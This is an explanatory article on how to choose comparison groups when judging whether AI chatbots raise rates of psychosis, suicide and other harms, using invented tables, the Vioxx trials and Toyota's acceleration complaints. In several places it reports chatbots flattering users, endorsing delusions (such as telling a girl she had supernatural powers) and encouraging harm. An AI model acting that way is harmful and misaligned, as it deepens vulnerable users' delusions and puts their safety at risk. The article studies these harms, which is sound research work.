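# How to Choose a Comparison Population When Judging Whether a Deployed AI Raises Harm Rates

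## What an AI's harm rate has to be compared with

A comparison population is a group of people, or a period of time, whose harm rate is used to estimate what the rate among a product's users would have been without it. Epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness and injury in populations, choose one to find out whether a drug, a job or a machine leaves people worse off. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now require the same choice. Driverless cars have crashed, and some users of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have become psychotic (lost touch with reality, usually through delusions or hallucinations) or died by suicide.

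In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, a count that is already old. Among that many people, some will have a first psychotic episode this year, some will die by suicide and some will die on the road, even if ChatGPT has no effect on them. A list of such cases, however long, does not show whether the product added any. The extra cases may look just like the others, and nobody reading them one at a time could reliably pick them out. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people to psychosis or only attract notice from people who were already ill. To distinguish those possibilities, researchers have to know what happens to similar people without the chatbot.

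### Rates and what distorts them

In an invented town, 10,000 adults use a chatbot and 10,000 do not. Researchers follow everyone for a year and record each first psychotic episode. They also know who had chronic insomnia before the year began. The figures are also invented, and are far higher than real ones so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Invented figures | Users | New cases | Rate per 1,000 | Non-users | New cases | Rate per 1,000 |
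|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 4,000 | 24 | 6 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 |
| No insomnia | 6,000 | 6 | 1 | 9,000 | 9 | 1 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 30 | 3 | 10,000 | 15 | 1.5 |

Incidence is the number of new cases in a population over a stated period, here 30 among users and 15 among non-users. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a stated moment or during a stated period. If another 100 users were already ill on the first day, that day's prevalence among users would be about 1%, but they would not change the incidence. Because people join and leave, epidemiologists divide new cases by person-time, the sum of the time each person was observed. A user who signs up at the start of July and stays until the end of December adds half a person-year. Everyone in this town stays all year, so users and non-users each contribute 10,000 person-years.

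The rate ratio is the users' rate divided by the non-users' rate, 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2, where 1 would mean no difference. The rate difference is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 extra cases per 1,000 person-years, or 15 people in this town. The two measures can leave very different impressions, because doubling a very rare harm may add a handful of victims, while a 10% rise in a common one may add thousands.

A causal claim depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same 10,000 users had they not used the chatbot, or had they used a stated alternative. Nobody can observe that, so non-users stand in for it, but in this town they are a poor substitute. The chatbot has no effect on the harm rate, since people with insomnia have 6 cases per 1,000 whether they use it or not, and everyone else has 1. Users have twice the rate of non-users only because insomnia was already four times as common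 among them. This is confounding, a distortion that arises when users and non-users already differ in something that affects the harm.

Confounding can just as easily hide a harm. Suppose that only 1,000 of the users had insomnia and 4,000 of the non-users did, and that this time the chatbot doubles every user's risk. The users then have 30 cases (12 with insomnia and 18 without), the non-users also have 30 (24 with and 6 without), and the rate ratio is 1. The totals alone would make the chatbot look harmless even though it doubled its users' risk.

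Comparing users who have insomnia with non-users who have insomnia corrects both mistakes, but only if the researchers recorded the insomnia before anyone started using the chatbot. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible loop in which a delusion causes excitement, the excitement reduces sleep, and the lost sleep worsens the delusion. If a chatbot can start that loop, then insomnia is partly a result of using it. Matching users and non-users on their current sleep would therefore remove some of the effect the researchers were looking for.

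Selection bias is distortion caused by how people get into the data. In the town from the table, researchers who cannot follow everyone might have to advertise for users. If all 30 affected users come forward but only half of the unaffected ones do, the users' rate will appear to be about 6 per 1,000 and the rate ratio about 4, though nobody's health has changed.

### Four questions with different comparisons

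People arguing about chatbots and mental health tend to mix up four questions: how many users are in trouble, whether users are in trouble at a higher rate than other people, whether chatbot use causes any difference, and whether one version of a system is worse than another. They often offer good evidence on one question as an answer to another.

Counting users in trouble, or estimating their share of all users, requires a clear definition of trouble but no comparison population. A company needs this figure to decide how much crisis support to build, and the percentages OpenAI has published about distress among its users are of this kind. The figure doesn't show how many of the cases the product caused, which could be none even if the figure is large, or all of them even if it is small.

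The survey in the Astral Codex Ten post also gives a rate without a usable comparison. Its author asked readers, without telling them the topic beforehand, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of "AI psychosis", where "close" meant themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. The 4,156 respondents described 77 cases. If each had about 150 such people, that is roughly 1 in 8,000, which the author rounds to a yearly incidence of 1 in 10,000. To check the method, he asked the same readers about identical twins and people named Michael, and his estimates were close to the known rates for both. The method seems reasonable for an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is all the post offers. But "AI psychosis" involves AI by definition, so people who never use a chatbot automatically have a rate of zero and can't serve as a comparison group.

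To find out whether users have a higher rate than non-users, researchers have to drop the "AI psychosis" label and count the same outcome in both groups, under the same definition and over the same period. The result can depend heavily on which outcome they choose. Of the 60 survey cases that looked like AI psychosis and were described clearly enough, 19 people already had a psychotic illness before using the chatbot, and another 19 had some other risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas but remained mostly normal. Only 6 had no known risk factor and were now fully psychotic, and the post bases its strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year on these. A study of first psychotic episodes would not count the 19 with an existing illness, even though a chatbot may have made some of them much worse. A study of relapses or hospital admissions could detect that.

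A higher harm rate among users, even if measured well, doesn't show that the AI caused the harm. Dohnány and colleagues cite work from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot users were lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent. But they add that isolation leads people to use chatbots more often and for longer, so heavy use could cause these problems, result from them, or both. They have also seen chatbot use contribute to emerging psychosis and mania in their own UK clinics, but concede that causality is hard to infer from anecdotal reports. To settle the causal question, researchers need a comparison group that resembles the users in everything that affects the harm except their use of the AI. Random assignment produces such a group, apart from chance differences. A few researchers have run randomised studies of chatbots, but the rest have to find or construct a comparison group.

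Judging whether one version is worse than another is in some ways easier, because it doesn't require a comparison with non-users. It compares people who used the old model with people who used the new one, ideally at the same time and without having chosen which they used. Laboratory tests can help by showing which behaviours differ. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other, which is a reason to expect a more agreeable version to do more harm. The study doesn't provide a harm rate, because no person took part, and ranking two versions would not show whether the better one is safe.

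### Choosing the alternative

"Without the system" can mean several different conditions. A person who did not open a chatbot at two in the morning might have done nothing, used a search engine, called a friend, waited for a therapist's appointment or opened a different chatbot. If a chatbot's model has just been replaced, its users might otherwise have had the earlier one. For a driverless taxi, the usual alternative is a human driver.

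Suppose, again with invented numbers, that among 1,000 isolated people, 10 reach a crisis within a year if they have nobody to talk to, 8 if they talk to a chatbot, and 4 if they see a therapist every week. The chatbot's rate ratio is 0.8 compared with having nobody to talk to and 2 compared with weekly therapy. Both ratios are correct, so the same data could lead to a headline that the chatbot doubles crises or one that it prevents a fifth of them.

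Which of the two matters depends on the decision. A regulator considering a ban should care about what people would use instead, which is often not a therapist. Dohnány and colleagues say people use chatbots for support partly because of long waits for psychotherapy, and they note that some users report benefits, including fewer suicidal thoughts. A health service that could pay for either therapists or chatbots does need to compare the two. A company about to replace a model needs to compare the new model with the earlier one, and a comparison with no AI will not help it much. A comparison with a search engine has the narrower purpose of helping isolate what conversation adds, because a search engine supplies much of the same information without holding a conversation.

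A friend is the hardest alternative to define. The argument that chatbots feed delusions relies largely on comparing them with other people. According to Astral Codex Ten, when somebody voices a bizarre idea, other people reject it or at least nod politely and end the conversation. A chatbot may agree and elaborate. But the people thought to be most at risk have few friends, so their realistic alternative may be no conversation at all.

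The rules for what counts as a case can also bias a comparison between technologies. Psychiatrists usually don't diagnose a delusion when many people share the belief. The post's example is QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers. QAnon spread through sites such as Facebook and 4chan, and it counts as non-psychotic because it has so many followers. If a chatbot gives a thousand people different strange beliefs, each may qualify as psychotic. The chatbot would then produce more diagnosed psychosis than social media, even if both damaged people's grip on reality equally.

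### Rofecoxib: one drug, two comparators

Drug regulators faced a similar problem with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The US Food and Drug Administration gave the drug a faster review because it might cause fewer stomach problems than existing drugs, and approved it in May 1999, according to the agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, and in blood platelets it helps make thromboxane, which promotes clotting. COX-2 drives inflammation, but it also helps make prostacyclin, which opposes clotting. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 but not COX-1. In theory, this makes it less harmful to the stomach, but it could also make clotting more likely, because it reduces prostacyclin without reducing thromboxane.

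In the VIGOR trial, reported in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to rofecoxib or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. Patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 confirmed upper-gut events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, against 0.1% on naproxen. The researchers described this difference as a lower incidence with naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2.

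Five years later, the journal's editors stated the comparison the other way round, as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen. Their editorial, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), disclosed that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group, and that at least two of its authors had known of them months before publication. The full count was 20 heart attacks in 2,698 person-years on rofecoxib and 4 in 2,699 on naproxen, a relative risk of 5.00 (95% confidence interval 1.68 to 20.13). This ratio could mean that rofecoxib multiplies heart attacks by five or that naproxen prevents four in five of them, and the counts alone can't show which.

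Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety, recounts that Merck told an FDA advisory committee in February 2001 that the whole excess came from naproxen's protective effect. The FDA's reviewer could not rule this out but doubted that it was the only explanation. Merck's explanation had some laboratory support. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, cite figures in which naproxen suppressed platelet clumping by 93%, about the same as low-dose aspirin at 92%. They concluded that the VIGOR result could have occurred because rofecoxib promoted clots, because naproxen prevented them, or both. Randomisation had dealt with confounding, but the trial had no group of patients who took neither drug.

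Mukherjee and colleagues compared the heart attack rate for rofecoxib in VIGOR, 0.74% a year, with the rate in the placebo groups of four earlier aspirin trials, which was 0.52% a year among 23,407 people. The difference suggested that the drug caused harm, but they cautioned that rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack, so VIGOR's patients might have exceeded 0.52% without taking any drug. By the corrected count, VIGOR's naproxen group had a rate of about 0.15% a year, well under a third of the rate in the placebo groups. At face value, this supports Merck's claim that naproxen protected patients against heart attacks, but it is weak evidence because the two sets of patients were probably too different to compare and the naproxen group had only four heart attacks.

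The missing placebo group came from APPROVe, a trial Merck funded to see whether rofecoxib prevents growths in the large bowel from returning. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. They randomly assigned 2,586 people to a placebo or to rofecoxib at half the VIGOR dose. A committee that did not know which treatment each person had received confirmed 46 clotting events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in 3,059 patient-years on rofecoxib and 26 in 3,327 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11) and a difference of 0.72 per 100 patient-years. A placebo does not protect the heart, so a protective effect of naproxen could no longer explain the excess. Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on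 30 September 2004.

A comparison group's rate is also an estimate, and chance can move it as easily as the rate of the group under suspicion. In the first 18 months of APPROVe, the two groups had similar rates, which the FDA gave as the reason nobody had stopped the trial sooner. After that, the rates were 1.71 for rofecoxib and 0.38 for placebo. Most of the widening came from the placebo rate, which had fallen by two-thirds and now rested on six events, while the rofecoxib rate rose only modestly. The apparent delay in risk did not hold up in the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), which followed patients after they stopped treatment and used a somewhat different set of outcomes. It reported a hazard ratio (roughly, a rate ratio) of 1.79 with no substantial change over time, and described the data as compatible with an early rise in risk.

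Placebo and naproxen were each the right comparator for a different question. APPROVe, which used a placebo, could show that rofecoxib itself raised the risk, but not which painkiller an arthritis patient should take, since its participants did not need one long term. VIGOR was directly relevant to that choice, and Merck's explanation mattered less to it than the argument over that explanation suggested. Someone who would otherwise have taken naproxen had a higher risk of heart attack on rofecoxib, whether because rofecoxib caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them. By the corrected figures, there were about 6 more heart attacks and about 8 fewer serious stomach complications per 1,000 patient-years on rofecoxib than on naproxen.

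Later evidence separated the two effects. *Vascular and upper gastrointestinal effects of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Bhala, Emberson and colleagues, 2013) pooled 280 trials that compared drugs of this family with placebo. COX-2 drugs as a class raised major vascular events (heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths) by about a third, with a rate ratio of 1.37. Naproxen's rate ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.27, which is consistent with modest protection but not with preventing anything close to four in five events. The stomach results also depended on the comparator. VIGOR's patients had fewer serious complications on rofecoxib than on naproxen, but COX-2 drugs raised such complications by a factor of 1.81 compared with placebo. They looked safer next to naproxen because naproxen raised these complications by a factor of 4.22.

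Celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug, may instead have looked safer than it was because of its comparators. In the CLASS trial, its makers compared it with two older painkillers, ibuprofen and diclofenac, and found no significant difference in cardiovascular events. Mukherjee and colleagues suspected at the time that diclofenac might itself promote clotting and so mask an increase. Bhala and colleagues later estimated diclofenac's rate ratio against placebo at 1.41, almost the same as the COX-2 drugs'. Comparing two products that raise risk equally will make both look harmless. A study that finds one chatbot no worse than its competitor could make the same error if it has no comparison group of people who used neither.

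## How cases of harm come to be known

A harm rate can include only cases that somebody noticed and recorded. Epidemiologists call this process ascertainment. A harmless product will look dangerous if a larger share of cases is recorded among its users than in the comparison population, and a dangerous product can look harmless if the share is smaller.

With chatbots, people select themselves into the data at two points. First, only some users tell the chatbot about their distress, which limits what a company can find in its logs. Later, after harm occurs, only some people tell a doctor, a reporter or a support group that a chatbot played a part. These may well be different people, since someone who confides in a chatbot because it feels private may be especially unlikely to mention it to a doctor.

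### Telling a machine

Well before ChatGPT existed, psychologists had evidence that people open up to computers. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues gave people a health-screening interview with a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen. A hidden person operated the figure for some participants, and software ran it for others. The researchers separately varied which of the two they told participants to expect. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less reluctance to disclose and less effort to make a good impression. Who actually operated the figure affected only how usable participants found the system. So the effect seems to come from the belief that no human is listening, and the interviewer's conversational skill may have little to do with it. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* describes a related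 study by the same group with 239 adults. Lucas, who led it, told USC Today that people admit different things in person and anonymously.

Current users give similar reasons. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) draws on a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems. Most often, they had turned to AI, even when care was within reach, because they feared that telling a person would burden their families, expose them to judgment, or set off consequences they could not control. One interviewee in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) sometimes felt stupid typing out a thought, then reasoned that "it doesn't matter — it's just AI". Both studies recruited people who already used chatbots this way, so they explain the motive well but can't show how common it is. There is also some contrary evidence from medicine. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information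 Disclosure?* cites research suggesting that distrust of algorithms may outweigh the feeling of privacy when the stakes are high.

If people tell chatbots more than they tell others, chat logs will contain distress that no other record does. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analysed chat histories from users of AI companions. Among the conversations in which users revealed most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People with lower well-being may also disclose more, so these figures don't show that the companion caused the distress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users and 1,000 similar non-users have suicidal thoughts this year, and that 300 of the users tell a chatbot while 50 of the non-users tell a doctor. Comparing the chat logs with the medical records would show six times as many cases among users, although the true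 numbers are equal.

A chatbot also leaves a transcript. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that he had admitted a dozen people that year with psychosis after long sessions with AI. Most told him about their AI use themselves and showed him the chats on their phones, and one brought a printout. Relatives mentioned it in the remaining cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took away her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a low fever when she arrived at hospital, after a week of cold symptoms and no sleep.

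Other influences leave much less of a record. A family can't reread three months of a friend's spoken remarks, or what a preacher said to one member of the congregation. When a family looks for an explanation, the chatbot is often the only possible cause with a complete written record, and that alone will make it appear in more case histories than other influences. The record is still useful because it is dated, so a reader can sometimes see whether a strange belief was already there in the first message or appeared only after weeks of encouragement.

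### A year of rising numbers at Anthropic

Changes in disclosure can also produce a trend. The largest study of its kind is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. The researchers had a Claude model rate conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange leads a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They measured the potential for harm because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, in a sample of about 1.5 million from one week of December 2025.

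Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down for longer. To look for a trend over time, the researchers therefore sampled more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%.

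The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it took place over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Conversations on personal topics such as relationships also became more common, which would raise the overall share, but the share rose within those topics too. Signs of vulnerability in users grew substantially, though Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that users' lives had got that much worse. They suggest that users may have become more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or that the group of people who rate conversations may have changed.

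The troubling share of rated conversations could rise even if users behaved as before. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about failed code or wrong sums. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 rated conversations, 200 of them troubling, the troubling share is 2%. If 4,000 complaints about basic errors then disappear and nothing else changes, the same 200 conversations make up 3.3% of the remaining 6,000.

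Easier disclosure explains the growth in visible vulnerability better than it explains the rise in disempowerment ratings. A user who mentions a bereavement this year but would not have mentioned it last year adds directly to the count of vulnerable users. Disempowerment ratings also depend on Claude's replies, so more openness would raise them mainly by giving Claude more occasions to answer badly, and real people would read those bad answers. Anthropic says it can't disentangle the explanations, but comparing Claude's replies to users who disclosed similar things, month by month, would help to separate a change in the users from a change in the model.

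### Accounts from users and their families

The second selection happens after the harm, when someone decides whether to report it. The Human Line Project, a Montreal support group for people who believe AI has harmed them or somebody close to them, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 185 usable accounts. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of clinically experienced raters coded each account and judged that 102 described delusions. In 50 of those, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs.

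The two kinds of witness described rather different illnesses.

| Feature described | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
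| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% (form did not ask) |

Part of this is to be expected, because each witness can observe different things. People who have lost insight, meaning they cannot recognise that they are ill, will not usually report having lost it. A wife sees her husband withdraw but may never see what the chatbot wrote to him. All four reports of suicide necessarily came from other people. Morrin and colleagues add that families may report mainly the more severe or conspicuous cases. The forms may also matter, since the one for relatives asked directly whether the person had become isolated and whether they had described the AI as conscious.

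The last row of the table shows that 32.4% of all 185 accounts mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. This doesn't mean that the other two-thirds of the victims had been well before, because the form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among users who wrote for themselves, more than half reported one.

Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these accounts. People who used a chatbot without trouble had no reason to fill in the form, and many who did come to harm will never have heard of the group or connected their illness with AI. The researchers had no medical records to check the accounts against. Pairs of raters reading the same text reached only moderate agreement on whether delusions were present. Morrin and colleagues present the data as an early safety signal. The data serve that purpose well because they show what kinds of harm to look for and suggest that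 relatives notice things users leave out.

News reports and the Human Line accounts contain different mixes of harm. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the most frequent outcome. In the Human Line accounts, delusions outnumbered suicidal thoughts by about nine to one. Newspapers are much more likely to report a death than a delusion that passes, and people with AI delusions are presumably more likely to contact a group known for helping with them. Neither source shows which harm is more common among chatbot users.

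### What reaches the medical notes

Hospital records should be less affected by self-selection, because people don't seek treatment to complain about AI. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 people who had used one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested at their request, according to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that 38 patients had possibly come to harm. The main problem was delusions for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or for company.

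A chatbot appears in such notes only if a clinician asks about it or the patient or a relative mentions it, and the clinician then thinks it worth writing down. Danish psychiatrists did not routinely ask. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI use is not yet a standard question when a patient is first assessed, and that few patients raise it themselves. It cites a US survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. The users were more likely than non-users to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so many probably had a chance to mention it.

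Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, asked consecutive first-time visitors to a German psychotherapy outpatient clinic whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered between October 2025 and March 2026, 245 (30.1%) had. In the Danish notes, which should have captured any kind of chatbot use, about 0.2% of patients had a mention. The clinics differ, and chatbots had spread further by the time of the German study, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, so most chatbot use evidently went unrecorded in the Danish notes.

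The omissions are unlikely to be random. A psychiatrist has reason to record that a patient thinks ChatGPT is sending divine messages, but not that a patient asked it for a recipe. The 38 harmed patients are 30% of the 126 whose notes mention a chatbot, which almost certainly overstates the risk among patients who use chatbots, because harm makes a mention more likely. They are 0.07% of all 54,000 patients, which probably understates how many came to harm, because staff missed so much. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. He attributes part of the rise in mentions of harmful use over the period to growing awareness among the staff who write the notes.

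Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, covering 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. They searched the notes for AI-related words and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, which left 73. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Requiring a psychotic diagnosis makes the cases more alike, but it excludes patients whose eating disorder or suicidal thoughts got worse without psychosis, and so might have excluded many of the Danish cases.

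The 28 patients are 0.013% of those in the search. Some have compared this figure with OpenAI's percentages, but the two measure different things. Of the 28, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but the way doctors take a history could produce the same pattern. When somebody becomes psychotic for the first time, the clinical team and the family look hard for whatever changed in the preceding months. They have less reason to do so for a patient on a fifth admission, whose records already contain an explanation. The raters judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases, and 25 of the patients had taken psychiatric medication before.

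Clinicians recall cases that a keyword search would miss. In January 2026, The New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A summary headed *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots* reports that more than 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Many also mentioned benefits, such as patients who understood their diagnosis better. The survey is good evidence that clinicians in many places are seeing such cases. But clinicians with a striking case had more reason to talk to a reporter, and the number who described emergencies is hard to interpret without the total number of patients that all the clinicians treated.

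A few of the individual accounts are more informative. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that AI use had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people she assessed for violent felony charges in one year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. Her account includes a denominator, though people facing such charges are a very unusual group. A psychologist at Vanderbilt reported seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, while the record search at the same hospital found 28 cases in more than three years. If the seven are among the 28, one psychologist supplied a quarter of the hospital's known cases, perhaps by asking more often or by treating the patients most at risk. If they are not, the search missed them. Adding up cases from different sources could also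 count the same patient more than once, since one person could appear in a hospital's records, a newspaper and a support group's files.

### Toyota and the effect of publicity

Reports of harm also depend on what people have recently heard. In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people in it. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled millions of vehicles because a floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal. In January 2010 it recalled millions more because the pedal itself could stick. Congress held hearings, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, received a surge of complaints about unintended acceleration. By mid-February 2010 those complaints alleged 34 deaths since 2000, and by late May the total had risen to 89. Some of the newly reported crashes had happened years earlier, and owners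 or families reported them only after hearing of a possible cause.

Many people suspected the electronic throttle, and NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine it. In February 2011 the two agencies announced that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration. NHTSA confirmed that the trapped and sticking pedals were defects and thought that many of the other drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. It attributed the timing and volume of the complaints largely to publicity. NASA's engineers cautioned that not finding an electronic cause did not prove that none existed.

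An Oklahoma jury reached a different conclusion in October 2013. The case, Bookout v. Toyota, concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that corrupted memory could shut down a task that controlled the throttle. He also said that NASA had wrongly believed the memory had a form of error protection. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide punitive damages.

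The verdict doesn't contradict the agencies' explanation for the surge. The jurors decided only whether a defect had probably caused one crash, which happened two years before the publicity began, not how many of the other complaints had the same cause. There were also real defects. Floor mats trapped pedals, and in 2014 Toyota admitted misleading the public about its safety problems and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. The complaints helped expose a hazard, but the monthly count was a poor guide to how often cars accelerated out of control. Measures of disproportionality, which compare the mix of reports about different products, have the same problem when the publicity concerns only one make.

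Chatbot reports have arrived under similar conditions. In most of the Human Line accounts that give a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). Morrin and colleagues mention both changes as possible reasons for the cluster, along with growth in use. But press coverage of AI delusions was growing at about the same time, and the form opened only in August, when harm from the previous few months would have been fresh in people's minds. The dates alone can't show whether the product got worse or the problem became better known.

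### Asking people chosen without regard to harm

Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing people before anyone knows who has come to harm, then asking all of them the same questions. Diel and colleagues did this within one clinic. They found that 121 of 197 chatbot users had turned to one in a personal crisis, and that 82 of those 121 had not found it helpful. An unhelpful answer isn't necessarily harmful, everyone in the study had already sought treatment, and 236 of the 1,048 patients skipped the question about chatbots. But the study's data include users who had no complaint, whom the Human Line form and the newspaper could not cover.

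Surveys of the general public need very large samples to detect rare harms. If 1 person in 10,000 has a chatbot-related psychotic episode in a year, a survey of 1,000 people will usually find none, and researchers would need about a million respondents to expect 100 cases. Scott Alexander's survey of Astral Codex Ten readers avoided this problem by asking respondents about people close to them, a technique called network scale-up. The 77 cases came from 4,156 respondents, who together could report on about 623,400 contacts. Respondents did not know the topic in advance, so people who knew of a case had no special reason to take part.

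Alexander checked his guess of 150 contacts per respondent by using the survey to estimate how many people are identical twins (0.3%, against a true rate of about 0.4%) and how many are named Michael (1.2%, against 1.3%). The results suggest that the guess is reasonable. But the survey can still miss cases of psychosis, because a friend can hide a delusion or stop calling, whereas everyone knows a friend's name and most know if he has a twin. Alexander accepts this, describing his figure as the rate of psychosis severe enough for friends to notice.

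Mistaken reports instead raise the estimate, and they distort it more for a rare condition than for a common first name. Only 1.7% of respondents, about 70 people, reported any case. If 1 respondent in 100 mistook a friend's odd enthusiasm for psychosis, that would add about 40 false cases. Something like this apparently happened, since Alexander judged that a third of the 66 descriptions clear enough to classify fell short of psychosis.

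Converting the count to a yearly rate adds uncertainty too. Alexander treated the 77 cases as roughly one year's worth because chatbots had been popular for about a year. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high. Chance alone gives the main estimate a range of about 1 in 6,500 to 1 in 10,300, and the range is far wider for the strict estimate, which is based on six people. His readers are also richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people, though he thinks these differences roughly cancel out and that his readers' friends are more typical.

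A repeat of the survey could easily fix some of this. It would first ask, without mentioning AI, whether any of the respondent's contacts had a psychotic episode in the past twelve months, and only then whether that person had been using a chatbot before the episode began. Respondents would then report episodes among non-users as well, and news stories about AI would have less influence on which episodes they remembered. They would still know more about a friend's hospital stay than about his chatbot use, so some users would be counted as non-users.

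## What incident reports can show without a user count

When a new suspicion about a drug arises, regulators usually have reports from doctors, patients and companies but no survey, and often no reliable count of the people who took the drug. In the United States, the FDA collected these reports for years in a system called FAERS and moved them to a successor, AEMS, in March 2026.

Raw totals of such reports are nearly useless, because there are more reports about widely used drugs. Lloyd (2025) illustrates this with two human painkillers in *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a dispute over a veterinary drug. UK data contain 4,605 reports of gastrointestinal problems with paracetamol and only 1,284 with meloxicam. But such problems make up 15.1% of all paracetamol reports and 42.7% of all meloxicam reports. Comparing these shares is called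 disproportionality analysis, and it uses a product's total number of reports as a rough substitute for its number of users.

### The calculation

Suppose a regulator holds 500 reports about chatbots. All the figures are invented.

| Invented reports | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | c = 30 | d = 270 | 300 |

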